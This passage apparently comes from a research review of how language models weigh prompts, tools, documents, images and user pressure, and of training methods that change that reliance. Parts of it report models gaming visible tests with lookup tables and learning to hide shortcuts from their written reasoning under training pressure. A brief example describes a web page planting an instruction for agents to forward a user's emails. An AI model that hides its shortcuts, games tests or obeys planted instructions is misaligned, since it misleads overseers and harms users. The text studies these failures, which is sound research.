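Difficulty does not explain every conflicting result. When Basu and Chakraborty removed single sentences from the distilled 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's reasoning on school maths, the model changed its answer 91% of the time. When Jia and Mu altered steps written by a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, it gave a wrong answer only 5.1% of the time. The models differ in size, but the first test also measured changed answers, while the second measured wrong ones.

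Basu and Chakraborty removed a sentence and asked for the answer in a new prompt. Jia and Mu left a false statement in the text and let the model go on writing, so it could check the statement against the question. In the TV example, the figure is still 24% in the question but 20% in the altered reasoning. If the model corrects the figure and answers 7.2%, the test will suggest that the model doesn't depend on its reasoning, even if its answer depends on every sentence it wrote after the correction.

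In Xin's puzzle, a model had to redo all the earlier swaps to correct a wrong arrangement, and no model did so more than 6% of the time. The same models might look much less dependent on their written reasoning if mistakes were easier to spot.

Han and colleagues also count it as a failure when a model corrects a mistake without mentioning it. Reinforcement learning could therefore lower a model's score by making it better at silent correction, even if it is no more likely to decide its answer before reasoning. Their results are stronger evidence that training makes the written reasoning a less complete explanation of the answer than that it makes the reasoning useless to the model.

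### Leaving out what mattered

None of these tests would reliably catch the model that adjusted its working to reach the professor's 48. To detect that the reasoning left something out, researchers need to know what else influenced the answer, so they often plant a hint and check whether the reasoning mentions it.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) examined hard science questions on which a planted hint had changed the model's answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of these cases, and a distilled 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did so in 54.3%. Yet hiding the reasoning changed Qwen3's answer probabilities less than the DeepSeek model's. Jia and colleagues treat this as a fault in the measure. It may also show that a model can openly acknowledge a hint and still be able to follow it without the written reasoning.

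Training can make omissions more common. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation*, showed that training pressure on written reasoning can lead a model to hide what it is doing. Google reported an accidental case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites this case to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

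### Routing information through the reasoning

Jia and colleagues define omission with mutual information, the same quantity that measures evidence reliance. If *P* is the prompt, *C* the chain of thought and *A* the answer, the reasoning is complete when:

*I*(*P*; *A* | *C*) ≈ 0

Someone who has read the reasoning should learn almost nothing more about the answer from the prompt. Suppose the reasoning arrives at 36 but the model answers 48. Someone who read only the reasoning would expect 36, and only the professor's guess in the prompt explains the 48.

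Researchers tried four changes to reinforcement learning to encourage complete reasoning. All four keep the model's attempts and rewards the same and change only how the model learns from them. In CoT Gradient, the most consistently successful of the four, only the reasoning tokens contribute directly to the weight updates. Another, the update mask, prevents the answer tokens from attending to the prompt during those updates. Both make it harder for training to strengthen a direct route from the prompt to the answer.

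In the first experiment, a 1-billion-parameter model solved arithmetic problems that came with a guess from "a Stanford professor", which was right 75% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model increasingly followed wrong guesses but seldom mentioned them. All four changes made the guess appear in the reasoning much more often, and CoT Gradient also improved accuracy when the guess was wrong. These counts can overstate how often the model mentioned the guess, because they include any reasoning that contains the guessed number, and a correct calculation will contain that number whenever the guess is right.

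A second experiment avoids this problem. A 4-billion-parameter model had to repair faulty programs and was rewarded for passing tests shown in the prompt. It learned to pass nearly all of them, often by storing the expected outputs in a lookup table, but its success on hidden tests levelled off at about 32%. After ordinary reinforcement learning, its reasoning almost never revealed the table. Three of the four changes tested (CoT Gradient, the update mask and one other) made the reasoning reveal it much more often, and the same pattern appeared in a 12-billion-parameter model. The fourth change did not help, and none of the four stopped the model from using lookup tables.

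CoT Gradient also helped with hints that the model had not seen in training. Jia and colleagues used it to train Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems without hints, then tested the model with wrong hints. It solved as many ordinary problems as a model trained in the usual way, and it followed the wrong hints about as often. But when it followed a hint, its reasoning reflected the hint in about 90% of cases, whereas the usually trained model's reasoning did so less often as training went on.

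## When should a model set its evidence aside?

A model that is given a wrong hint would do better to ignore it. Search results can also be out of date, programs can fail and users can be mistaken, so a model should weigh each piece of evidence by how reliable it is.

### Weighing a tool against memory

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model is 90% sure that the answer is A. It then calls a tool, which reports B. If the tool is right 80% of the time, Bayes' rule gives the probability of B:

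*p*(B | report of B) = (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.31

If a model is 90% confident in answer A, and a tool that is right 80% of the time reports B, the only alternative, the model can calculate how likely B is. It divides the probability that B is true and the tool reports it by the total probability that the tool reports B, which includes mistaken reports when A is true. The result is about 31%, so the model should keep its answer but become less sure of it. If the tool is right 99% of the time, the probability of B is about 92%, and the model should switch. The two answers are equally likely when the tool's accuracy is 90%, the same as the model's initial confidence in A.

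Neither always following the context nor always answering from memory is a sound training target, because a model can be more accurate if it chooses between them based on its confidence. Suppose a model is 99% confident in its answers to half the questions and 60% confident in the rest, and its accuracy matches its confidence. If a tool is right 80% of the time on both halves, always following the tool gives 80% accuracy and always answering from memory gives 79.5%. Following the tool only on the less certain half gives 89.5%.

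The calculation assumes that the model knows the tool's accuracy and that the tool's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. Real models have to estimate reliability from the clues they have. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue for judging a change of answer by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer turns out to be right. By that standard, a model that follows a 99% reliable tool has judged well even when the tool is wrong.

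### Confidence and plausibility

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, measured how models settle such conflicts, using a graded form of entity substitution. They gave six models 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, sports records and news, along with documents in which they had changed the answer by varying amounts. For example, they multiplied doses by factors from 0.1 to 10, and replaced a name like Bob Green with Rob Greene, the fictitious Bilgorn Grevalle or the absurd Blob Lawnface.

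The models followed a document less often when its answer was further from the truth or when they had given their own answer a higher probability beforehand. A rise of 10 percentage points in that probability lowered the rate of following the document by about 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. Both effects go in the direction that Bayes' rule requires, but they were so weak that many errors remained. When a model's own answer was right and the document's was wrong, GPT-4o gave the document's answer on 61% of questions, and the Claude Opus model of the time did so on 31%. When only the document was right, both followed it on about 90% of questions.

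Wu and colleagues then tried a simple correction that kept the model's original answer if its confidence in that answer ranked higher than its confidence in the answer it gave with the document. GPT-4o's accuracy on these conflicts rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. It wrongly followed the document on 10.7% of questions, down from 30.4%, but wrongly kept its own answer on 8.5%, up from 2.1%.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often documents are wrong. Judging by the accuracy figures, the document was right in half of the test's conflicts and wrong in the other half. If documents were wrong in fewer than about a quarter of conflicts, the same correction would do more harm than good.

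### Agents with faulty tools

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models with three tools: web search, a second language model that summarised documents, and a program that ran code. They took correct tool results and changed only the part that affected the answer. The adoption rate is how often the false content reached the agent's final answer. The override rate is the adoption rate on items that the model usually got right without the tool.

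| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Document summaries | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

These figures are for plausible errors, such as search results that name Olaf Scholz, a former German chancellor, as the current one. Agents adopted glaring errors less often. When the search results gave an unrelated answer, such as "11" for the chancellor, agents adopted it 12.6% of the time. In a smaller search test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted plausible errors about half the time and had override rates of 33–40%.

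Some of this trust is reasonable. Across six of the 14 models, accuracy on the search questions averaged 94% when the search results were correct, far above what any of the 14 managed from memory, so an agent should usually believe its search tool. It should usually believe the output of code too, since real computers seldom make arithmetic errors. The agent also can't tell which of its own answers are right, so the override rate counts some sensible decisions as failures.

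That defence doesn't cover giving "11" as a chancellor's name, and it doesn't excuse silence about a suspected error. When two Qwen models passed on a wrong number from the code tool, they mentioned a conflict in 88–96% of those runs, and their reasoning contained the correct value in 64–73%. Across the search and code tests, agents warned the user in only 4.2% of the answers that contained adopted errors.

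Six models adopted wrong numbers from the code tool 40.2% of the time, but only 1.8% of the time when the user supplied the same output. The two conditions also differed in whether the agent had a tool to call, so the source alone may not explain the gap. For web search, the models adopted wrong numbers about equally often whether the output came from the tool or the user.

Reliability scores had little effect. Yang and colleagues attached a score to the false search results and told the models to take it into account. On average, the models adopted the false results 71.5% of the time when the score was 0.10 and 73.7% of the time when it was 0.95. A result with a reliability of 0.10 should carry very little weight, so this is the clearest departure from the Bayesian standard in the study.

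Shapira and colleagues found more sensible behaviour in Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two GPT-5.6 models, which followed a false claim more often when the stated accuracy of its source was higher. The two studies used different models and presented the information in different forms. Shapira and colleagues stated in a plain sentence how often the source had been correct, which may be easier to use than a score attached to a search result.

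### Attempts to make agents more sceptical

Instructions helped a little. Yang and colleagues told agents to compare results with what they already knew, which reduced adoption of false search results from 75.4% to 67.6% but also reduced accuracy with correct results from 94.2% to 90.9%. Telling agents to check conflicting results with further tool calls reduced adoption less, to 70.0%, and left accuracy unchanged.

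Further training did not reliably help. The SFT data included examples of agents resisting false search results, DPO trained agents to prefer resisting false results over adopting them, and GRPO rewarded correct answers whether the search results were true or false. Each cell in the table gives accuracy with correct search results, followed by adoption of false ones.

| Model | Before | SFT | DPO | GRPO |
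|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 92.8% / 83.1% | 90.7% / 78.6% | 91.1% / 78.4% | 92.1% / 80.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94.5% / 68.8% | 85.6% / 78.6% | 93.8% / 67.4% | 94.7% / 71.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 95.5% / 67.2% | 91.9% / 71.6% | 95.2% / 66.1% | 95.5% / 68.1% |

A plausible false result may look just like a true one, and if the model's own knowledge is weak, training can't teach it to tell them apart. For code, however, linear probes on the activations of these three models distinguished correct from false results almost perfectly, with AUROCs of at least 0.993. Shifting the activations along the direction separating the two usually made the models adopt the tool's results less often, but it clearly improved accuracy with false results only in Qwen3-30B. The strongest shift made all three models less accurate even when the tool was right.

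### The pull of the user's opinion

A user's opinion is also evidence, though often weak. In *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, Koneru, Joe and colleagues (2026) tested user opinions against material from the US National Climate Assessment. They asked 19 open models to rate the scientific confidence in 770 claims on a four-level scale. In some prompts, the user said that researchers disagreed with the correct rating. That appeal to authority cut Mistral-7B's accuracy from 52.9% to 4.3% when the prompt contained only the claim.

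Giving the models more material from the assessment didn't always protect them. The table shows their accuracy under the appeal to authority, and each row adds material to the one above.

| Material in the prompt | Mistral-7B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 4.3% | 26.9% |
| Summary of the evidence | 38.1% | 16.6% |
| Gaps in the research | 35.8% | 11.7% |
| Explanation of the confidence rating | 58.6% | 47.3% |

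Koneru and colleagues suggest that a list of uncertainties with no overall judgement makes it easier for a model to agree with the user. But the user's message ended with "Please rate it accordingly", so a model may have been obeying that request rather than changing its assessment of the evidence.

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users too readily, may be part of a more general tendency to accept claims in the prompt. Shapira and colleagues attributed the same false claims to different sources and found that credible outside sources swayed models far more than users did. Telling the model that the user would never see its answer made little difference, which is evidence that it was not simply trying to please the user.

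### Too trusting and too stubborn

A single model can give evidence too much weight in one case and too little in another. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) had Gemma 3 12B choose between two latitudes for a city, then showed it advice from another model with a stated accuracy. They compared its final confidence with the result of the Bayes calculation used in the example of A and B. Gemma gave opposing advice too much weight compared with supporting advice. But it changed its first answer only 13.1% of the time when that answer was visible, compared with 32.5% when it was hidden, even though seeing the answer again gave it no new information about the city.

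*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found both failures on the same questions. Qwen3.5-9B adopted a user's unsupported wrong answer 24.5% of the time, but switched to the answer in a supplied passage only 50.5% of the time. The second figure is weaker evidence of a failure than it seems, because the passages were false and the benchmark counted following them as correct.

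The two failures can coexist because how much a model relies on a source depends on cues that track reliability only loosely, such as whether a number came from a tool or whether an earlier answer is still visible. Raising or lowering that reliance overall therefore tends to exchange one failure for the other. When He and colleagues used a method that filters opinions out of the prompt, Qwen followed the user only 9.3% of the time, but it followed the passage only 31.3% of the time. Their own method has the model mark which words are pressure and which are information, then adjusts attention to each separately. With this method, Qwen followed the user 6.0% of the time and the passage 60.2%.

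### Why tests need both right and wrong evidence

As Wu and colleagues point out, a model can excel at a test that contains only wrong documents by ignoring every document. The climate study probably contains an example of this false robustness. Gemma-3-270M, the smallest model, scored 54.2% on bare claims both with and without the appeal to authority. But "high" was the correct rating for 53.9% of the claims, so a model that always gave that rating would have seemed just as resistant to the appeal.

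Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, use signal detection theory to separate good judgement from general stubbornness. Let *H* be how often a model gives way when the user is right, and *F* how often it does so when the user is wrong. Then:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher *d′* means the model is better at telling valid corrections from false ones, and a higher *c* means it is more reluctant to accept corrections of either kind. Suppose one model accepts 90% of valid corrections and 50% of false ones, while another accepts 50% and 10%. The second looks much safer in a test with only false corrections, but both have a *d′* of 1.28. They differ only in *c*, which is −0.64 for the first and +0.64 for the second.

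Instructing a model to change its answer only for good reasons mostly made it more reluctant to change its answer at all. Llama 3.3 70B gave way to 97% of wrong users who claimed authority without the instruction and 11% with it, but its acceptance of correct users also fell, from 99% to 38%. The users in this experiment offered nothing the model could check, so it could tell correct users from wrong ones only by re-examining its own answer.

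The same pattern appears in comparisons between models. Shapira and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time and followed credible sources 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. Opus looks far less sycophantic on the first measure, but it also followed credible sources much less often, even though half of the suggestions were correct.

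Training a model to resist unsupported pressure can make it worse at using evidence to correct its mistakes. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B to resist such pressure. On fact-checking questions, the model abandoned correct answers 33 percentage points less often, but it also used a reference note to correct its mistakes 54 points less often. Training on examples of both resisting pressure and updating on evidence reduced this conflict but did not remove it.

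A two-sided test also has to show what changed the model's answer, since a user may give a good reason and apply pressure at the same time. *BeliefScope* (Guo and Cui, 2026) varies the two separately, so each scenario appears with neither, with each one alone, and with both.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should carry out one task in each pair and decline or ask for clarification on the other, for example because a tool fails or two records disagree. A pair counts only if the agent gets both right, much like pair accuracy for images, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%.

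### Information and instructions

A source's reliability should affect whether a model believes it, but not whether the model follows its instructions. Suppose an agent looks up a hotel and finds a web page with a price, followed by an instruction for AI agents to forward the user's emails to the owner. The agent can use the price as data, but it should refuse the instruction however accurate the page's prices are, because whoever wrote it has no authority over the agent. The agent isn't ignoring evidence when it refuses, and the instruction may even be a good reason to distrust the rest of the page.

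Models can, to some extent, separate what they accept as true from what they are permitted to do. Basta and colleagues also tested the same models as customer-support agents that were allowed to change an account's email address only after a system message confirmed the user's identity. Llama 3.3 70B, which had given up almost every correct answer under pressure, never made the change without that confirmation in 960 conversations. Ministral 3B changed the address in 36% of the conversations in which an unverified user claimed authority. The pressure came from users, not from text in tool results, so this is only indirect evidence about how the models would treat the hotel page.

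## Which training makes a model depend on its evidence?

Developers can make a model depend more on its evidence by changing the training data or the training loss. They can also leave the model unchanged and change how they generate text from its probabilities. Each approach has worked in at least one experiment, but the gains were mostly limited to evidence similar to that used in training, and several methods made the model worse at something else.

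### Adding counterfactual examples

Filtering out redundant examples nearly stopped the decline in Llama2-7B's reliance on documents, but it requires a dataset that stores documents separately from questions, and many instruction datasets don't. Goyal and colleagues therefore also tried adding examples whose documents contradict the model's memory. When a training document gives Bangkok as the capital of Thailand, memory and the document support the same answer, so training can strengthen reliance on either. If the document gives Chiang Mai instead, memory supports a wrong answer, and relying on memory raises the loss.

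The researchers added passages with substituted names to two instruction datasets. In Alpaca, the additions equaled 10% of the original data, and the tuned model followed altered biographies considerably more often. In TULU, they equaled only 1%, and the model's reliance on the passage kept falling almost as much as before. Neither version helped with altered quotations, such as "Absence makes the heart grow" ending with "heavy". The model had apparently learned how to treat passages with swapped names without learning to follow the prompt in general.

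The additions to Alpaca also cut accuracy on SQuAD, the reading comprehension benchmark, from 76% to 62%. Goyal and colleagues attribute the drop to the added examples discouraging factual answers, while SQuAD's passages agree with the facts. But a model that had only learned to follow passages would not lose accuracy on SQuAD, because the passages contain the answers. The model may have partly learned to avoid answers it remembered. Adding true passages in the same format would penalize that habit during training.

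Another remedy from the same paper is to train only the transformer's query and key matrices, which determine how much attention each token gets. Other weights store more of the model's factual knowledge, so this should redirect attention without teaching the model many new facts. The method improved reliance on passages about invented world events, but not on altered biographies or quotations, and it can lower scores on standard benchmarks.

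### Questions that need the picture

Ye and colleagues built training questions that require the image and that the model answers correctly some of the time but not always. To check both conditions, they sampled 16 answers to each question with the image and 16 without it from an untrained 7-billion-parameter model. They measured necessity as the success rate with the image minus the rate without it, and counted a question as learnable if the 16 answers with the image included both right and wrong ones.

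Learnability matters because a model trained with GRPO learns little from a group of attempts that are all right or all wrong. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, a group of five has mixed results with probability 1 − *p*⁵ − (1 − *p*)⁵. This is about 94% (1 − 0.031 − 0.031) when *p* = 0.5, but about 23% (1 − 0.774 − 0.0000003) when the model nearly always answers correctly, at *p* = 0.95. Reward-variance filtering also favours questions with mixed results, but it does so regardless of whether answering them requires the evidence.

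The new questions were about coordinate plots like the one with point K8. Each of 720 plots came in two versions that differed in one fact. For each version, one question described a point only by a relation, such as "the point with the smallest y-coordinate", and asked for one of its coordinates. Another question asked for the point's label. This gave 2,880 training questions. Without the images, the untrained model answered 0.3% of them correctly on average. Both conditions were met by 92.9% of the questions.

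The researchers then used ordinary GRPO, rewarding correct answers and correct formatting. The training plots had 8 or 12 points. The table shows accuracy on new plots with 20 points.

| Question | Untrained | 30 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes the point by a relation | 42.5% | 74.0% | 87.5% |
| Names the point | 62.0% | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| Names the point and marks it with an arrow | 61.0% | 82.0% | 89.0% |

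Training had included only the first of these question types. Across four pairs of runs, the models trained on real plots found the described point 35 percentage points more often, on average, after 30 steps. Blind training on gray canvases produced almost none of the improvement.

Keeping the image in the prompt was not enough to make the model depend on it. In another condition, the model was trained on the same plots with captions that revealed the answers. It earned almost the maximum reward for correctness, but when tested with the plots alone, it gained only 12.0 points, compared with 32.3 for training without captions.

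The reward was also a poor guide to when to stop training. In the main run, it passed 97% of its maximum by step 13, but accuracy on the 12- and 20-point development plots kept rising until step 75. Even at a 97% success rate, about 14% of groups of five would contain at least one wrong answer, so some learning could continue.

The skill carried over to two sets of coordinate questions that the researchers had built before the training data. Pair accuracy rose from 76.8% to 94.8% on one and from 72.8% to 93.7% on the other. On marked plots and tables in other visual formats, it changed by at most 5.3 points. Ye and colleagues have not yet tried the method on natural images.

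Training only on constructed plots also made the model worse at other visual questions. The researchers trained the model for 30 steps on each of several mixtures of constructed questions and ordinary ones from ViRL39K, a public training collection. Before this training, the model scored 50.9% on held-out ordinary questions.

| Constructed share | Change in finding described points | Accuracy on ordinary questions |
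|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 points | 54.8% |
| One third | +27.5 points | 51.9% |
| All | +33.0 points | 41.9% |

When one third of the training questions were constructed, the model kept more than 80% of the gain in finding points and scored about three points lower on ordinary questions than it did with ordinary training. Each mixture had only one run, so the exact trade-off is uncertain.

### A loss that compares images

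Ordinary DPO compares two answers to the same image, which is why a preference for certain wording can lower its loss. MDPO, the method that Wang and colleagues proposed, adds a comparison in which the answer stays the same and the image changes. If *m* is the original image, *m*′ a damaged copy, *q* the question and *y* the preferred answer, the added loss is:

image loss = −log σ(*r*(*m*, *q*, *y*) − *r*(*m*′, *q*, *y*))

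Writing out the DPO reward *r*, with *p* for the model in training and *p*₀ for its frozen copy, gives:

*r*(*m*, *q*, *y*) − *r*(*m*′, *q*, *y*) = β (log [*p*(*y* | *m*, *q*) / *p*(*y* | *m*′, *q*)] − log [*p*₀(*y* | *m*, *q*) / *p*₀(*y* | *m*′, *q*)])

The first logarithm measures how much more likely the answer is with the original image than with the damaged one. The second measures the same thing for the frozen copy. The loss therefore falls only if the choice of image affects this answer's probability more than it did before training.

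Suppose the frozen copy gives the answer a probability of 0.2 with the original image and 0.1 with the damaged one. If training doubles both probabilities, the ratio remains 2 and the loss stays at 0.69, so making the answer equally more likely with both images doesn't reduce the loss. If the probabilities instead become 0.4 and 0.05, the ratio rises to 8 and, with β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.63.

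Probabilities of 0.08 and 0.01 would give the same ratio, but the preferred answer would be less likely than before training. To prevent this, MDPO adds a third term, −log σ(*r*(*m*, *q*, *y*)), which encourages the model to keep the answer's probability above its starting level.

The damaged image was a random crop of less than 20% of the original. This worked better than using an unrelated photograph, which Wang and colleagues think is too easy to recognise as wrong. The table shows the results for Bunny, the 3-billion-parameter model that had learned about as much from DPO without images as with them. AMBER is a benchmark of image descriptions.

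| Measure | Before | DPO | MDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMHalBench answers with invented details | 58% | 56% | 42% |
| AMBER descriptions with invented details | 64.9% | 58.9% | 37.7% |
| Objects in the image that AMBER descriptions mention | 75.6% | 74.1% | 67.4% |
| Score on questions with a false claim about the image (0–6) | 0.83 | 1.50 | 4.17 |

The MDPO model may have invented fewer details partly because it said less, since it also mentioned fewer of the objects that were in the images. Saying less can't easily explain the result in the last row, which is the best sign that MDPO made the model use images more. But MMHalBench has only 96 questions, and just 12 of them contain false claims.

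### More wrong images, and a less favourable comparison

A model trained against one wrong image may learn to detect only one kind of mismatch. If the wrong image shows a green apple instead of a red one, for example, the model might learn to check colour and still overlook a pear. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, therefore compared the correct image with several wrong ones at once:

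image loss = log(1 + Σ exp[*r*(*m*ᵢ, *q*, *y*) − *r*(*m*, *q*, *y*)])

The sum runs over the wrong images *m*ᵢ. With only one wrong image, the formula reduces to MDPO's image loss. The researchers chose wrong images that differed from the correct one in varied ways, and found that using three worked best. They also retrained three models with the older methods. The table gives the share of MMHalBench answers with invented details.

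| Model | Before | DPO | MDPO | Three wrong images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51.0% | 37.5% | 49.8% | 32.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 18.1% | 11.5% | 14.9% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.3% | 18.8% | 21.3% | 13.5% |

MDPO did worse than ordinary DPO on all three models, the opposite of the original result. The new comparison used a different grader and different preference data, in which people had marked preferences for particular segments of each answer. If the preferred and rejected answers differ mainly in details that contradict the image, the model is less able to tell them apart by style, and ordinary DPO may already require it to use the image. Better preference pairs might then provide much of the benefit of a better loss.

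The method with three wrong images tied with ordinary DPO on the larger Qwen model. On MMVP, a benchmark built from pairs of images that a common vision encoder confuses, it beat ordinary DPO by only 0.3 to 1 point, so the large reductions in invented details don't imply an equally large improvement in telling similar images apart.

### Teaching a model to prefer the document's answer

Ordinary DPO can train a model to rely on a document if which answer is preferred depends on that document. *Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses passages with altered facts. One passage describes the English footballer Bobby Moore as American and names Željko Komšić as the US president. When asked who leads Moore's country, the model should prefer an answer that reasons from the passage to Komšić over one that reasons from the real facts to Charles III.

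The table shows how often each model gave the passage's answer to the simplest questions in the paper's benchmark, ConFiQA. The SFT models were trained on the same preferred answers, but without the rejected ones.

| Model | Before | SFT | Context-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 61.5% | 63.2% | 92.3% |
| Llama3-8B | 35.8% | 36.9% | 69.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.3% | 39.4% | 78.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | 24.0% | 24.8% | 74.3% |

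Bi and colleagues conclude that SFT fails to teach the general lesson. But the SFT models barely changed, even on questions like those in their training data, so the training may have been too weak for a fair comparison.

Context-DPO also helped on other material. One test used Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, with passages altered by entity substitution. The share of replies that gave the passage's answer rose from 51–61% to 89–98%. The models also got better at using corrected facts that the prompt told them to accept. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests factual answers without a document, changed by about two points at most.

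In these preference pairs, the true answer is always the rejected one. A model could therefore lower its loss partly by avoiding what it remembers, the same shortcut that might explain the SQuAD result. The TruthfulQA scores show that models trained with Context-DPO don't avoid what they remember in every setting, but they don't measure how the models treat true passages.

Results on newer models are mixed. In *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), Context-DPO raised exact-match accuracy on the simplest ConFiQA questions from 49.0% to 76.7% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 44.0% to 52.7% for Mistral-7B, but left Qwen3-8B at about 64%. Other training methods raised Qwen3-8B to between 84% and 94%, so it could learn the task. On FaithEval, whose conflicts involve chains of reasoning instead of swapped facts, Context-DPO barely changed Llama's and Qwen's scores and lowered Mistral's.

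ProbeRAG, the paper's own method, did best in that comparison. It uses a probe on the model's activations to detect which sentences in a document conflict with the model's knowledge, marks those sentences, and trains the model to attend more to them. Training worked best when it increased this attention moderately. When it pushed too hard, attention to the conflicting sentences kept rising but accuracy fell, presumably because the model attended too little to the question and the rest of the document.

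### Rewarding a response to the image

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, brought a similar comparison into reinforcement learning. They examined 200 errors by a 3-billion-parameter model after GRPO and attributed 67% of them to misreading the image. Their method, PAPO, adds a term that compares the probability of each response with the image and with most of the image masked:

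*D* = *ρ* − log *ρ* − 1, where *ρ* = *p*(response | question, image) / *p*(response | question, masked image)

*D* is zero when masking makes no difference. If the response is four times as likely with the full image as with the masked one, *D* is about 1.6. The formula as published also grows when masking makes the response more likely, so it encourages the model to let the image affect its response but not necessarily to read the image correctly, which is left to the usual reward for correct answers.

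*D* also has no upper limit, so a model can keep increasing it by making its predictions for masked images more and more absurd, without getting better at reading intact ones. Wang and colleagues warn that this can eventually make performance collapse. Before a collapse, the model's output becomes more random both with and without the mask, so PAPO penalizes randomness in both cases.

Average accuracy across the benchmarks was 47.9% with GRPO and 49.9% with PAPO for the 3B model, and 58.8% and 61.7% for a 7B model. The headline gain of 17.5% comes from a comparison with DAPO, a GRPO variant whose 7B run collapsed late in training, so it overstates the benefit over a run that didn't collapse.

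The gains were larger on four benchmarks that depend more on the image, where the 7B model's average rose by 5.3 points over GRPO. About three quarters of that gain came from the object-counting benchmark, where accuracy rose from 73.9% to 89.8%. The other three improved by an average of 1.7 points. Counting is a reasonable test of image use, since a question's wording seldom reveals the number, but a gain mostly in counting is narrower than a general improvement in reading images.

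### Changing the output and leaving the weights alone

Context-aware decoding, which Shi and colleagues proposed in 2023, needs no training. The model predicts each next token twice, once with the document and once without it. The final probability of a token *t* is:

*p*′(*t*) ∝ *p*(*t* | document, question) × [*p*(*t* | document, question) / *p*(*t* | question)]^α

Both predictions also use the text written so far. The ratio in brackets measures how much the document raised the token's probability, and α controls how much to exaggerate that effect. At α = 0, the output is unchanged. The method only recombines probabilities the model computes, so the model's weights stay the same, but generating each token takes about twice the computation.

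Suppose a model gives Paris a probability of 0.95 and Lyon 0.05 without a document. With a passage that says Lyon, it gives Paris 0.6 and Lyon 0.4, so it would normally still answer Paris. Context-aware decoding with α = 1 multiplies each new probability by its ratio to the old one, so Paris gets 0.6 × 0.6/0.95 ≈ 0.38 and Lyon gets 0.4 × 0.4/0.05 = 3.2. After rescaling, Lyon has a probability of 89%. The method can only strengthen a response to the document that the model already has. If the passage hadn't changed the probabilities, both ratios would be 1 and the method would have no effect.

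This decoding method can also reduce accuracy. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* reports that it lowered exact-match accuracy on the simplest ConFiQA questions from 49.0% to 38.1% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 44.0% to 36.9% for Mistral-7B. One likely reason is that the formula amplifies every effect of the document, including its effect on words unrelated to the answer. A later decoding method, COIECD, raised the accuracy of both models and of Qwen3-8B in the same comparison.

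CK-PLUG, from *Parameters vs. Context* (2025), intervenes only where the document seems to conflict with what the model knows. It treats a token as a possible conflict if adding the document makes the model less certain about what comes next, as measured by entropy. It then scores the candidates for that token as follows:

score = α log *p*(*t* | question) + (1 − α) log [*p*(*t* | document, question) / *p*(*t* | question)]

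Here α = 1 favours memory and α = 0 favours the document. At α = 0.5, the two memory terms cancel, leaving half of each token's log-probability given the document, so the tokens keep their usual order. The results are consistent with this. When Llama3-8B read altered passages from Natural Questions, memory supplied 43.5% of the answers that came from either memory or the passage without the α adjustment, and 42.1% at α = 0.5. The share was 9.9% at α = 0 and 71.9% at α = 1.

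An automatic version sets α from the model's certainty with and without the document. It had modest effects on ordinary retrieval tasks. Llama3-8B's accuracy on HotpotQA's multi-article questions rose from 43.1% to 46.7%, while Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at filling in missing facts fell from 61.6% to 60.2%. Certainty is also an imperfect guide, because a model can be certain of something false, and certainty alone doesn't show whether a source is reliable.

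### The cost to other abilities

Training a model to stick to its documents can make it worse at following open-ended instructions. In *Dancing in Chains*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Vicuna-7B, a chat model, on questions and summaries that it had to base on supplied text. GPT-4's rating of how well the model followed open-ended instructions fell by 37.9%, from 0.79 to 0.49. Part of the drop came from the tuned model writing shorter answers, but the rating still fell by 22% among answers similar in length to the original model's.

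Training LLaMA-7B on general instructions after training it on supplied texts also did damage. Its score for staying faithful to the text in summaries and longer answers fell from 0.82 to 0.55.

Mixing the two kinds of data avoided most of the loss. The table shows the results for Vicuna-7B. RESET-S starts from the mixed model, samples several answers to each training prompt, and trains it further on 2,000 of the best-rated answers.

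| Training | Faithfulness, summaries and longer answers | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
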